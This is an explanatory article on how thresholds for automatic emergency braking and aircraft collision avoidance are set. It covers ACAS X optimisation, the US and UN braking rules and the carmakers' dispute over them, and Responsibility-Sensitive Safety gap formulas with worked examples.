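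But drivers learn to ignore alerts when too many are false. DiMatteo and colleagues argue that the right balance therefore depends on the alert. If an alert stays effective however often it sounds, designers can accept many false alarms to miss fewer inattentive drivers. Full braking is a poor choice for such frequent use because it endangers the people behind.

A driverless car has no driver whose vigilance could depend on the threshold. But people outside the car may still adapt, for instance by keeping a greater distance behind a car that often brakes unnecessarily.

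### A price or a cap

Designers can express the trade-off between the number of false activations, F, and the number of missed emergencies, M, in two ways. They can minimise F + λM, where λ (lambda) is the number of false activations considered as bad as one missed emergency, or they can minimise F while keeping M below a fixed limit. The UN requirement that an automated driving system perform at least as well as a competent human driver works like a fixed limit.

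Suppose that engineers can choose among three settings for a system that meets 500 emergencies in a million hours. The numbers are invented.

| Setting | Missed emergencies | False activations | Extra false activations per emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 100 | 2,000 | |
| Middle | 40 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Sensitive | 10 | 38,000 | 1,000 |

If a regulator allows at most 50 missed emergencies, engineers will choose the middle setting. They would choose the same setting if they valued a missed emergency at anything between 100 and 1,000 false activations, so the cap implies a value in that range even though the regulator never stated one. Lowering the cap to 10 raises the implied value to at least 1,000. Economists call this value a shadow price, which here measures how many false activations would be avoided by loosening the cap slightly. Caps and values correspond this neatly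 only when each further emergency takes more false activations to catch than the last, as it does here.

The two methods differ when conditions change. Suppose heavy rain makes the sensors worse, so that catching each emergency causes more false activations. If the threshold is chosen using fixed weights for missed emergencies and false activations, the best setting may now miss more emergencies, because catching them would cause too many false activations. A fixed cap keeps the number of missed emergencies within the limit, but the car brakes unnecessarily more often. In very bad conditions, the only way to meet the cap may be not to drive, which may be the right choice in a blizzard.

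A cap on risk gives the public a firmer promise of safety, while a penalty for risk keeps the system from sacrificing much of its service for a tiny gain in safety. Designers can combine the two, as the engineers of the newest collision-avoidance system for airliners did.

### Thresholds found by optimisation

Large passenger aircraft carry equipment that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older system, TCAS, extends both flight paths in straight lines, estimates how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass, and issues an instruction if both figures fall below set limits. Experts wrote its rules by hand, and the rules are hard to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that a small revision took nearly six years, and that more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts come during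 normal operations. About half come from aircraft that are deliberately flying 500 feet apart in height and can see each other.

In the newer system, ACAS X, the designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and small penalties to alerting, to strengthening an instruction and to reversing it. A computer then works out which action has the lowest expected penalty in each possible situation, so the system has no handwritten alert limits. In the version that gives vertical instructions, a situation consists of the height difference, both aircraft's climb rates, the time until they are close horizontally and the previous instruction.

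The method, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. In one situation shortly before the aircraft meet, the chance of a collision is 3 per cent if the system does nothing and 0.1 per cent if it issues an alert to climb. The average penalty is 300 for doing nothing and 1 + 10 = 11 for climbing, so the computer records "climb" and a penalty of 11 for that situation.

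Suppose that, a little earlier, the aircraft have a nine in ten chance of drifting safely apart and a one in ten chance of ending up in the situation just described. The expected penalty for waiting is one tenth of 11, or 1.1. If climbing now would leave a 0.005 per cent chance of collision, its expected penalty would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Waiting has the lower penalty, even though it doubles the risk of collision from 0.005 to 0.01 per cent, because it avoids nine unnecessary alerts out of ten. With a higher penalty for collisions, the computer would alert at once.

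The real calculation covers up to 10 million situations and takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). In flight, the system looks up values in the resulting table once a second and averages them over the positions the other aircraft might occupy.

In a simplified version, the method produced two rules that may seem odd. If two aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some way apart, the system waits to see which will end up higher, because an early instruction might send the pilot the wrong way. This rule surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The system also gives no instruction in the last five seconds, because the simplified model assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond. By then a climb or descent, the equivalent of braking, can't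 help, so e is zero. The full model allows for pilots who react faster.

The designers still had to choose the penalties, which took 15 months and nine versions. Every version was safer than TCAS in simulation, but the first gave nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, in which the system tells a pilot to climb and then to descend, or vice versa. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds. The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, which effectively banned it.

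The designers of ACAS X wanted it to match or beat TCAS on every measure, so they adjusted the penalties to bring the results within a set of caps. The last version met nearly all the caps. Holland and colleagues estimate that near-collisions occur 3.60 per cent as often with TCAS as with no system, and 1.48 per cent as often with ACAS X. ACAS X also issued fewer alerts than TCAS, though the paper gives the reduction as both 50 and 59 per cent.

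The comparison of alerts favours ACAS X because it used recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted, which leaves out any in which only ACAS X would have. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) avoided the problem by including recorded encounters in which either system would have alerted, along with simulated traffic equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It also found about 60 per cent fewer alerts with ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft.

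The safety gain was smaller in Europe, at 16 to 24 per cent when pilots followed their instructions and about 47 per cent when one of them did not. ACAS Xa gave an instruction in 85 per cent of very close encounters, against 97 per cent for TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that the encounters without an instruction all involved aircraft closing very slowly, and that the lack of an instruction did not reduce safety. So a system can alert in fewer close encounters and still prevent more collisions, if it alerts at better moments. TCAS remained slightly better in one altitude band when both aircraft carried collision-avoidance equipment. Since March 2025, EU law has let airliners carry either system, according to FlightGlobal.

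An optimised threshold depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. An early version of ACAS X issued 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS during landings on parallel runways, which its designers had not modelled. Streets are much harder to model than the sky. Five numbers can describe a vertical encounter between two aircraft, and most aircraft broadcast their altitude, but a junction full of cyclists, parked vans and children can't be described so compactly, and the lookup table grows quickly with each added variable. Katz and colleagues say that newer learning methods can do without a table but are often brittle.

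### Putting a price on lives

Many people object to any calculation that weighs deaths against comfort. A pedestrian gains nothing from a passenger's smoother ride and never agreed to the trade-off. The company that does the weighing also has a reason to give deaths a low weight, because its customers notice every needless stop, while a missed emergency is rare and usually hurts someone else.

A common argument is that every threshold weighs harm against performance, whether or not anyone writes the weights down. Uber's one-second pause and braking limits accepted some risk to people on the road in exchange for fewer false alarms, and nobody outside the company could examine that tradeoff until after the crash. Giving harm infinite weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the car would then never drive.

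Needless interventions also injure people, so choosing a threshold largely means weighing some injuries against others. In Holland and colleagues' simulations, TCAS itself caused nearly half of the near-collisions that still occurred when it was in use. Suppose that one false activation in 10,000 injures someone and that a missed emergency nearly always does. If the injuries are equally serious, preventing one missed emergency justifies at most about 10,000 false activations. Counting discomfort as well would lower that limit.

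This reply is right that a trade-off is unavoidable, but it doesn't settle who should choose it. In aviation, regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers develop the standards together. Katz and colleagues also describe methods that use these groups' preferences to infer the balance they want. They don't list passengers among the groups, but the process is much more open than a company setting its own limits.

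The reply also leaves open who should bear the risk. A single price minimises total harm but could leave pedestrians with most of it. Regulators could instead set separate caps for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. Cars might then stop more often, but a company could not make the ride smoother by putting people outside the car in more danger.

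## What do the rules for automatic emergency braking require?

The US rule for automatic emergency braking (AEB) limits both failures to avoid a collision and false activations, but it is much stricter about the first. Its track tests require a car to avoid any contact with the vehicle or pedestrian ahead, while only two tests check for false activations. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created the standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Congress had ordered such a standard in 2021. Most makers currently have to comply from 1 September 2029.

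### Speeds and tests

| | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the car must warn the driver and brake | 10 to 145 km/h | 10 to 73 km/h |
| Highest speed in the no-contact tests | 100 km/h | 65 km/h |

Between the speeds in the two rows, the system must still brake for an imminent collision, but the rule sets no minimum speed reduction.

In the vehicle tests, the car approaches a target vehicle that is stationary, moving slowly or braking. At the highest speeds, a robot also presses the brake pedal to imitate a driver who brakes too gently. In the pedestrian tests, mannequins cross the road, stand in the lane or walk along it, and in one test a child mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. The car has to pass several of these pedestrian tests in darkness as well as in daylight, with its headlights on low beam and on high beam.

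A car fails if it makes contact in even one test run. Carmakers asked to be allowed some failures, for example by having to pass only five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused in November 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). A car that avoids contact in 98 per cent of runs has an 87 per cent chance of passing seven in a row, but a better than 99.9 per cent chance of passing at least five of the seven. The rule also sets no limit on the number of runs. To be confident of passing them all, a maker needs a margin, which it can get, for example, by making the car brake earlier than most runs require.

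In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and may not sell a model they cannot certify. They also may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, so a driver tired of false activations can't simply disable the system.

### What AEB prevents

NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The agency estimated the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. These projections are based on track tests and data on how injuries vary with impact speed.

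Data from real crashes show that the AEB already on the road is much better at preventing crashes into the vehicle ahead than crashes with pedestrians. The evidence comes from a January 2025 study of 98 million vehicles by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA. AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46 per cent in models from 2015 to 2017, and by 52 per cent in models from 2021 to 2023. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent.

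An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a larger reduction in pedestrian crashes, about a quarter. But it found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. The no-contact tests target these weaknesses. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* also says that many current systems are unreliable at higher speeds and for pedestrians at night.

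The 52 per cent figure covers crashes in which a car with AEB hits something, so it excludes those in which AEB brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle behind runs into the car.

### Two tests for false braking

The rules include two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. Such plates can reflect radar much as a vehicle does. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. Both tests are run at 80 km/h, and the car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more of braking.

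That limit leaves room for noticeable false braking. The mildest of the typical Tesla incidents, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, would pass.

The tests show whether a system brakes falsely in response to two well-known triggers, but very little about how often it will brake falsely on the road. Suppose a system does so once every 100,000 kilometres, and testers drive 100 runs of 200 metres each, or 20 kilometres in all. Even if the track were as varied as a real road, they would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing a false activation. A track is much less varied, with none of the overpass shadows or guardrails on curves that truckers blamed for false braking in comments reported by Land Line.

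NHTSA agrees that the two tests are "not comprehensive". It chose them because it believed they represent the most common situations and address known engineering problems. In *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said that regulators would struggle to know how a new technology fails until it was on the road and producing data.

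### The UN's approach

UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, is more lenient about collisions than the US rule. In its tests, which go up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid a stationary car when approaching at up to about 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may still hit it at 35 km/h. Up to a tenth of the test runs may fail, which gives carmakers some of the tolerance they asked for in the United States.

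Its requirement on false reactions is broader. A maker must design the system to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent, and must demonstrate this to an approval authority. The assessment must cover a list of everyday scenes, such as a car ahead turning off the road or a curve lined with guardrails. These scenes are closer than a steel plate to the situations drivers complain about.

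The weakness of the UN duty is that it has no figure for how much false braking is too much, so the result depends on the assessor. The American tests are narrow, but anyone with a test track can repeat them and get a clear result. US law pushes the regulator towards such tests by requiring safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". Neither rule limits the number of false activations per million kilometres.

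### The carmakers' objection

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, argued in 2024 that requiring cars never to touch the target would make them brake unnecessarily more often. This is because a car has to decide earlier to avoid a collision at higher speed. A car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so it can wait until a stationary obstacle is 0.6 seconds away. From 80 km/h, it needs 27 metres and has to start braking when the obstacle is 1.2 seconds away. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.7 metres in that time, so they have time to stop at the kerb or step back onto it. Volkswagen made this point about pedestrians, and Toyota made a similar one about drivers ahead, whose intentions no system can predict.

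Honda and Bosch, a parts supplier, worried that current sensors could not make out distant objects well enough for cars to avoid contact at high speed without more false activations, according to Boigon.

The Alliance also simulated one of the tests with a hidden pedestrian and found that the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. A driver behind it could not react that fast, so the Alliance expected more rear-end crashes.

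NHTSA rejected these arguments in November 2024, mainly because the carmakers had no data. The Alliance's simulation showed what could happen after a false activation, but not that false activations would become more common. NHTSA also thought that well-designed systems would avoid them, for instance by using more than one type of sensor and updating their estimates as the car gets closer.

It had some evidence that makers could meet the standard without new technology. One car in its 2023 tests avoided contact in every scenario except some in which the vehicle ahead braked, and in those the car hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. That car cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it for the rule. In IIHS tests in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 per cent of 2023 models to 56 per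 cent of 2024 models. But neither result shows how often those cars brake falsely on the road, so they could have passed because their braking systems were too sensitive.

NHTSA's analysis of false activations is less convincing. The agency assumed that they would be as common under the rule as they are today, and reasoned that the rule would add little harm from them because most new cars already have AEB. Yet it expected large benefits because the rule would make AEB behave differently, and a system that brakes earlier and at higher speeds may also have a different false activation rate.

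NHTSA replied that the benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra false braking was unlikely to outweigh the benefits. A rough calculation supports this for the rule as a whole. If, as before, one false activation in 10,000 injures someone, it would take 240 million extra false activations a year to cancel out the 24,000 injuries prevented. The US has roughly 280 million cars and light trucks, so each would have to brake falsely almost one extra time a year on average.

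The margin is much thinner for the ban on contact, the requirement that makers most wanted to change. Volkswagen and Toyota asked NHTSA to permit contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that allowing this in pedestrian crashes would lead to one more death and about 2,200 more injuries a year, nearly all of them minor, a loss of 4.9 per cent of the rule's pedestrian benefits. By the same arithmetic, the gain from forbidding contact would be cancelled by about 22 million extra false activations a year, or one per vehicle every 12 or 13 years.

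That comparison leaves out the benefit of avoiding low-speed contact with other vehicles, which NHTSA could not estimate precisely, and the 1 in 10,000 figure is only a guess. Still, a favourable ratio for the whole rule doesn't show that its strictest part is worthwhile. NHTSA also defends that part without relying on the ratio, arguing that hitting a person with a car is unacceptable at any speed. According to its data, a pedestrian hit at even under 5 mph has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury.

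### Recalls as the remedy

The two sides also disagreed about how to respond if false activations do increase. NHTSA wants to handle them through defect investigations and recalls, because false activations have many causes and each needs its own review. The Alliance thought this unfair. It compared false braking to the injuries caused by early airbags, which inflated with great force to meet the standard of the time. NHTSA dealt with those injuries by changing the standard.

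NHTSA answered that false braking is more like a ruptured airbag inflator, an engineering failure that no standard requires. That is true of a car that brakes for a shadow, but less clearly true of one that brakes for a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb, since passing the tests may require braking before the system can predict what she will do.

Recalls also take time, and drivers bear the risk in the meantime. NHTSA spent more than four years on the Tesla investigation, and its Freightliner investigation was still open after three and a half.

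### Deciding which activations were false

Data on false activations would help to settle the argument, and carmakers are best placed to produce them. They record long test drives on public roads and can replay the recordings through different software to see when it would have braked. In principle, a maker could replay the same drives through its current AEB and through a version that passes the new tests, and compare the false activations.

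Deciding which activations were false is the hard part. In a simulation, engineers can run a scene with and without the braking and see whether the car crashes. On the road, the driver has usually dealt with the situation, so nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) describes three definitions of a necessary intervention from earlier research. Under the first, braking is necessary if a driver would have expected it; under the second, if the situation was dangerous by some measure; and under the third, if a collision was otherwise inevitable.

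Suppose a car is approaching a queue of stopped traffic. The software would brake 1.5 seconds before impact, but the driver has seen the queue, brakes hard and stops in time. The driver would call the software's braking unnecessary. It was also unnecessary by the test of whether a collision was inevitable, because the driver did stop. Someone who measures danger by the time to impact might call it necessary. But AEB exists for inattentive drivers, and an inattentive driver would have crashed without it. A maker's false activation rate therefore depends partly on how it defines unnecessary braking.

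Makers often have people label the recordings, and labellers can disagree about the same scene. A labeller may also count braking as correct when the software reacted to an object that does not exist, because the traffic happened to look dangerous at the time.

Betschinske and Peters propose a fixed rule instead. It assumes that the driver keeps to the car's actual path but never brakes, and that everyone else moves as in the recording. The activation counts as necessary if the car would then have hit something. Unclear cases count as false activations, so that no dangerous one is missed.

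Because of this caution, if a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps back, the rule counts the braking as false, since the recording shows her out of the car's path. A maker that tunes its system to lower this count could make it miss more emergencies.

Betschinske and Peters tried the rule on a deliberately simple AEB, which they ran on drone recordings of real traffic. It braked partially when a predicted collision was less than 1.6 seconds away and fully at less than 0.6 seconds. The table counts all its activations, necessary or not, except 108 that they could not judge because the recording ended too early.

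| Type of road | Distance driven by cars (km) | Activations | Kilometres per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 35,961 | 0 | |
| Highway exits | 20,776 | 14 | 1,484 |
| University campus | 124 | 1 | 124 |
| Roundabouts | 1,101 | 66 | 17 |
| Junctions | 602 | 169 | 3.6 |

The simple AEB activated about 400 times as often per kilometre at junctions as at highway exits. No maker would sell a system that intervened every few kilometres, but the type of road matters for real systems too. A maker could lower its reported rate just by doing more of its test driving on highways. A regulator that wanted to cap false activations per million kilometres would have to specify the mix of roads as well as the definition of "false".

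### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the main deadline by two years, to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers to 1 September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reads like a final decision. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment.

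The agency said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency was more optimistic in 2024, when it took the rapid improvement in the IIHS tests as a sign that makers would be ready. Both findings can be true because the IIHS result was for approaching a stationary car at 70 km/h, while the rule goes up to 100 km/h and includes pedestrians in the dark. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency said it was concerned that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

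The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and specify how to test whether AEB detects its own malfunctions. It leaves the no-contact requirement in place for now, but NHTSA is asking for comments and performance data on whether the rule is practicable, false activations and the safety risks of unexpected braking. In 2024, NHTSA dismissed the carmakers' warnings because they came without such data.

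The carmakers want changes to the rule as well as a delay. The Alliance sued in January 2025 to block the rule, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed it, according to National Law Review. John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, welcomed the proposal but said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake erratically and might lead makers to withdraw some models, Boursorama reports.

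Safety groups objected to the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called it unnecessary and asked the agency not to weaken the rule. She pointed out that the 2024 rule already gave makers more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. The second point is weaker, because a car with AEB may still fall well short of passing the rule's tests.

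If NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, delaying the whole change by two years would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems before they had to, or if the extra time led to systems that brake less often when there is no need.

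## How does a car calculate when it must brake?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually acts on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. This measure can miss obvious danger. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) imagine a car driving at 10 metres per second, 3 centimetres behind another that is doing 9.99. The gap shrinks by a centimetre a second, so the time to collision is three seconds, and a system that brakes at two seconds would do nothing. If the front car then braked, it would be too late to avoid a collision.

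Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, is a set of rules based on what would happen if the car ahead suddenly braked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the rules to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. Efficiently verifiable means that engineers can prove a car obeys the rules without working out everything that every other car might do. They wanted a proof partly because they think showing safety by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles.

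RSS has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The first has the simplest mathematics.

### The minimum gap

Suppose that the car ahead brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The minimum gap is the distance that the rear car covers minus the distance that the front car covers:

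d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time, b_r is its guaranteed braking rate afterwards, and b_f is the hardest braking its designers expect from the front car. The last two terms are braking distances. A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). If the total is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

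In this example, both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The front car may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car will brake at no less than 4.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
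| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Front car's braking distance | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Minimum gap | | 40.4 |

That is about two seconds' travel, which matches the two-second rule for human drivers that Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* describes. But the result depends heavily on how hard the rear car is guaranteed to brake. The next table also gives the number of cars a lane can carry per hour if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

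| Braking the rear car guarantees | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 3 m/s² | 58.75 m | 1,130 |

Raising the braking that the car guarantees from 3 to 6 metres per second squared more than doubles the traffic the lane can carry. But the car must then brake that hard whenever its gap becomes too short, for instance because someone cuts in, and it may be unable to do so on a wet road.

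The gap also depends on how hard designers assume the front car can brake. If they assumed that it could stop instantly, the gap at a guarantee of 4 would grow to 65.4 metres and the lane would carry about 1,020 cars an hour. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, defends RSS by arguing that a car that had to rule out every possible rear-end collision would have to assume the vehicle ahead had the brakes of a racing car, and would hold up everyone behind. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye.

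RSS is meant to guarantee safety, but it doesn't guarantee that traffic will flow, as *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) notes when applying the rules to air taxis. Simulations suggest that RSS can slow traffic considerably. In *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019), cars following RSS at a junction without traffic lights waited 20 seconds on average, even when only 200 cars an hour arrived in each lane. When arrivals rose from 400 to 800, the number getting through barely changed, because the junction was already blocked. A rival method that let cars communicate and gave each a clear right of way did better. The comparison covers one simulated junction and one way of applying RSS, so it doesn't show that RSS always blocks junctions.

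Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads. Weast adds that the values should suit local driving habits. In 2022 IEEE, an engineering standards body, published a standard that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. It has since approved an amendment and guidance on applying the standard.

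### Why no collision follows

The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front repeats a single step. Suppose the rear car starts with a safe gap. If the gap ever shrinks to the minimum, RSS requires a "proper response". The car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The minimum gap is long enough to prevent a collision during this response, even if the front car brakes as hard as designers expect. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next time it shrinks to the minimum.

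The formula only compares where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. It does this by assuming that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. Once their speeds are equal, the front car loses speed faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

With many cars on the road, each car applies the rule to every other car separately and obeys the strictest limit, which makes the rules quick to check. This works because the limits never conflict on a road where all lanes run side by side. A car may have to brake at b_r or more for the car ahead, and the car behind relies on it to brake at no more than b_f. Because b_f is higher than b_r, the car can do both. A rule that told cars to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car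 in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, where two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If every car responds properly, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formally verified proofs that the safety conditions are optimal.

### Where the assumptions fail

Most criticism of RSS concerns its assumptions. An important example is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which Intel funded. Koopman is the self-driving safety specialist who warned about Waymo's power cut.

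Koopman and colleagues found a collision that the formula misses. Suppose the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 8 and the front vehicle, say a loaded lorry, can manage only 4. With the other figures as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the lorry. But the rear car responds late and may be accelerating, so it can gain 1.9 metres on the lorry before their speeds match. If it were following any closer than that, it would hit the lorry. Koopman and colleagues fix this with a second formula that checks the gap at the moment when the speeds are equal.

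If designers avoid the problem by always assuming that the rear car brakes worse than the car in front, the gap is longer than necessary whenever the rear car brakes better. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) criticizes this approach and proposes a model that lets cars follow 0.45 seconds apart when they exchange data by radio with a delay of 0.1 seconds.

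Friction is a harder problem. If both cars are on ice and neither can accelerate or brake at more than 1 metre per second squared, the minimum gap at 20 metres per second is about 20 metres. That is half the 40.4 metres in the dry-road example, because the front car can't stop quickly either. But if the front car is on a cleared strip and can brake at 8 metres per second squared while the rear car is still on ice, the gap must be about 195 metres. Koopman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the front car's tyres are in a cleared track and the follower's are slightly to one side, on ice. Slopes and bends can also reduce how hard a car can brake.

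At 25 metres per second, the calculated safe gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on the combination of braking abilities. No single setting works for all of these cases, because a gap of hundreds of metres would be needlessly long on a dry summer road, while 40 metres can be far too short on ice. One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (the conditions the car is designed to drive in) into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and prove safety separately for each. The proof then holds as long as the car has picked the right region, and any uncertainty is about that choice.

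In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, which interprets images in words, makes a similar choice. Every two seconds it labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front camera's picture. A fixed table turns these labels into values for friction and visibility. Those values set the limits for an ordinary controller, which drives the car and updates its commands 20 times a second.

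The limits also reflect that braking and steering share the tyres' grip. A car rounding a bend of 60 metres radius at 12 metres per second uses 2.4 metres per second squared of grip just to turn. If the road offers 8 in total, 7.6 remains for braking, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. On snow that offers 3, only 1.8 remains, so the car has to slow down before the bend.

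In simulation, the system completed every trial and outperformed both a conventional controller and an earlier one that used a vision-language model. But its guarantee depends on the model's labels for the surface, which are limited to dry, wet and snowy, with none for ice. The model also checks the surface only every two seconds, in which time a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres.

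RSS also needs accurate sensing. In the example, if the car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 metre per second, it keeps a gap about 2.4 metres too short. Weast suggests adding distance to cover such errors, and relies on two independent sets of sensors to keep serious failures rare. He regards false detections as a comfort issue, since needless braking causes no crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But he says human drivers often follow too closely, so needless braking remains a danger.

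Finally, other drivers may behave worse than assumed. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a car that keeps the 40.4-metre gap and brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 23 km/h. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², it will stop with more than 20 metres to spare. Guaranteeing only gentle braking therefore leaves a reserve of braking and gives a smoother ride, but the longer gaps it requires reduce road capacity. In some cases no such reserve is enough, for example when the car ahead swerves away at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle.

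### Safe sets

RSS classifies every combination of gap and speeds as safe or dangerous. Engineers call the safe combinations a safe set, meaning the situations from which a car can still avoid a collision under stated assumptions. Safe sets can cover braking, steering and many other cases, and there are several ways to calculate them.

One way to calculate when a car must brake is to compute a reachable set, which contains every situation that a system could get into within a certain time from a given range of starting situations. If the set contains no collision, every start in that range is safe for that time. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) does this for emergency braking in a line of two or three cars. In a line of three, the middle car must brake hard enough to avoid hitting the car in front, but gently enough that the car behind doesn't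 hit it.

Nobody can simulate every possible starting state, so the method simulates one and calculates how much the result could change for nearby states. It then widens the simulated path into a tube that covers the paths from all of them. If the tube contains no collision, that group of starting states is safe. If the tube lies partly in the danger zone, the method splits the group into smaller ones and tries again, until it has either proved safety or found a crash.

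In one test a car followed another at 30 metres per second with a gap of 40 to 50 metres and a reaction time of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. Fan and colleagues divided these ranges into 170 combinations. Some were provably safe, but in one of the worst, with a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the cars could collide at up to 17.5 metres per second. Weighting the results by how common each combination is among drivers gave an average worst-case collision speed of 2.86 metres per second. The method therefore measures how severe the failures are as well as where they occur. But for a vehicle whose equations are unknown, it has to estimate from simulations how sensitive the results are, so the proof depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

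Engineers can also work backwards from collisions, much as the computer does for the aircraft system ACAS X. They mark every situation from which no available action can prevent a crash, and the remaining situations form the safe set. This gives the largest possible safe set, but the calculation grows very quickly with each extra car or pedestrian.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

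Control barrier functions avoid that calculation. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For car following, h could be the actual gap minus the minimum gap. They then require the car to act so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineers choose. If α is 0.5 per second, a safety margin of 40 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres per second, a margin of 4 metres by at most 2 metres per second, and a margin of zero not at all. The car can therefore approach the edge of the safe set but never cross it, provided that its model of the road is right and the brakes can always do what the condition requires.

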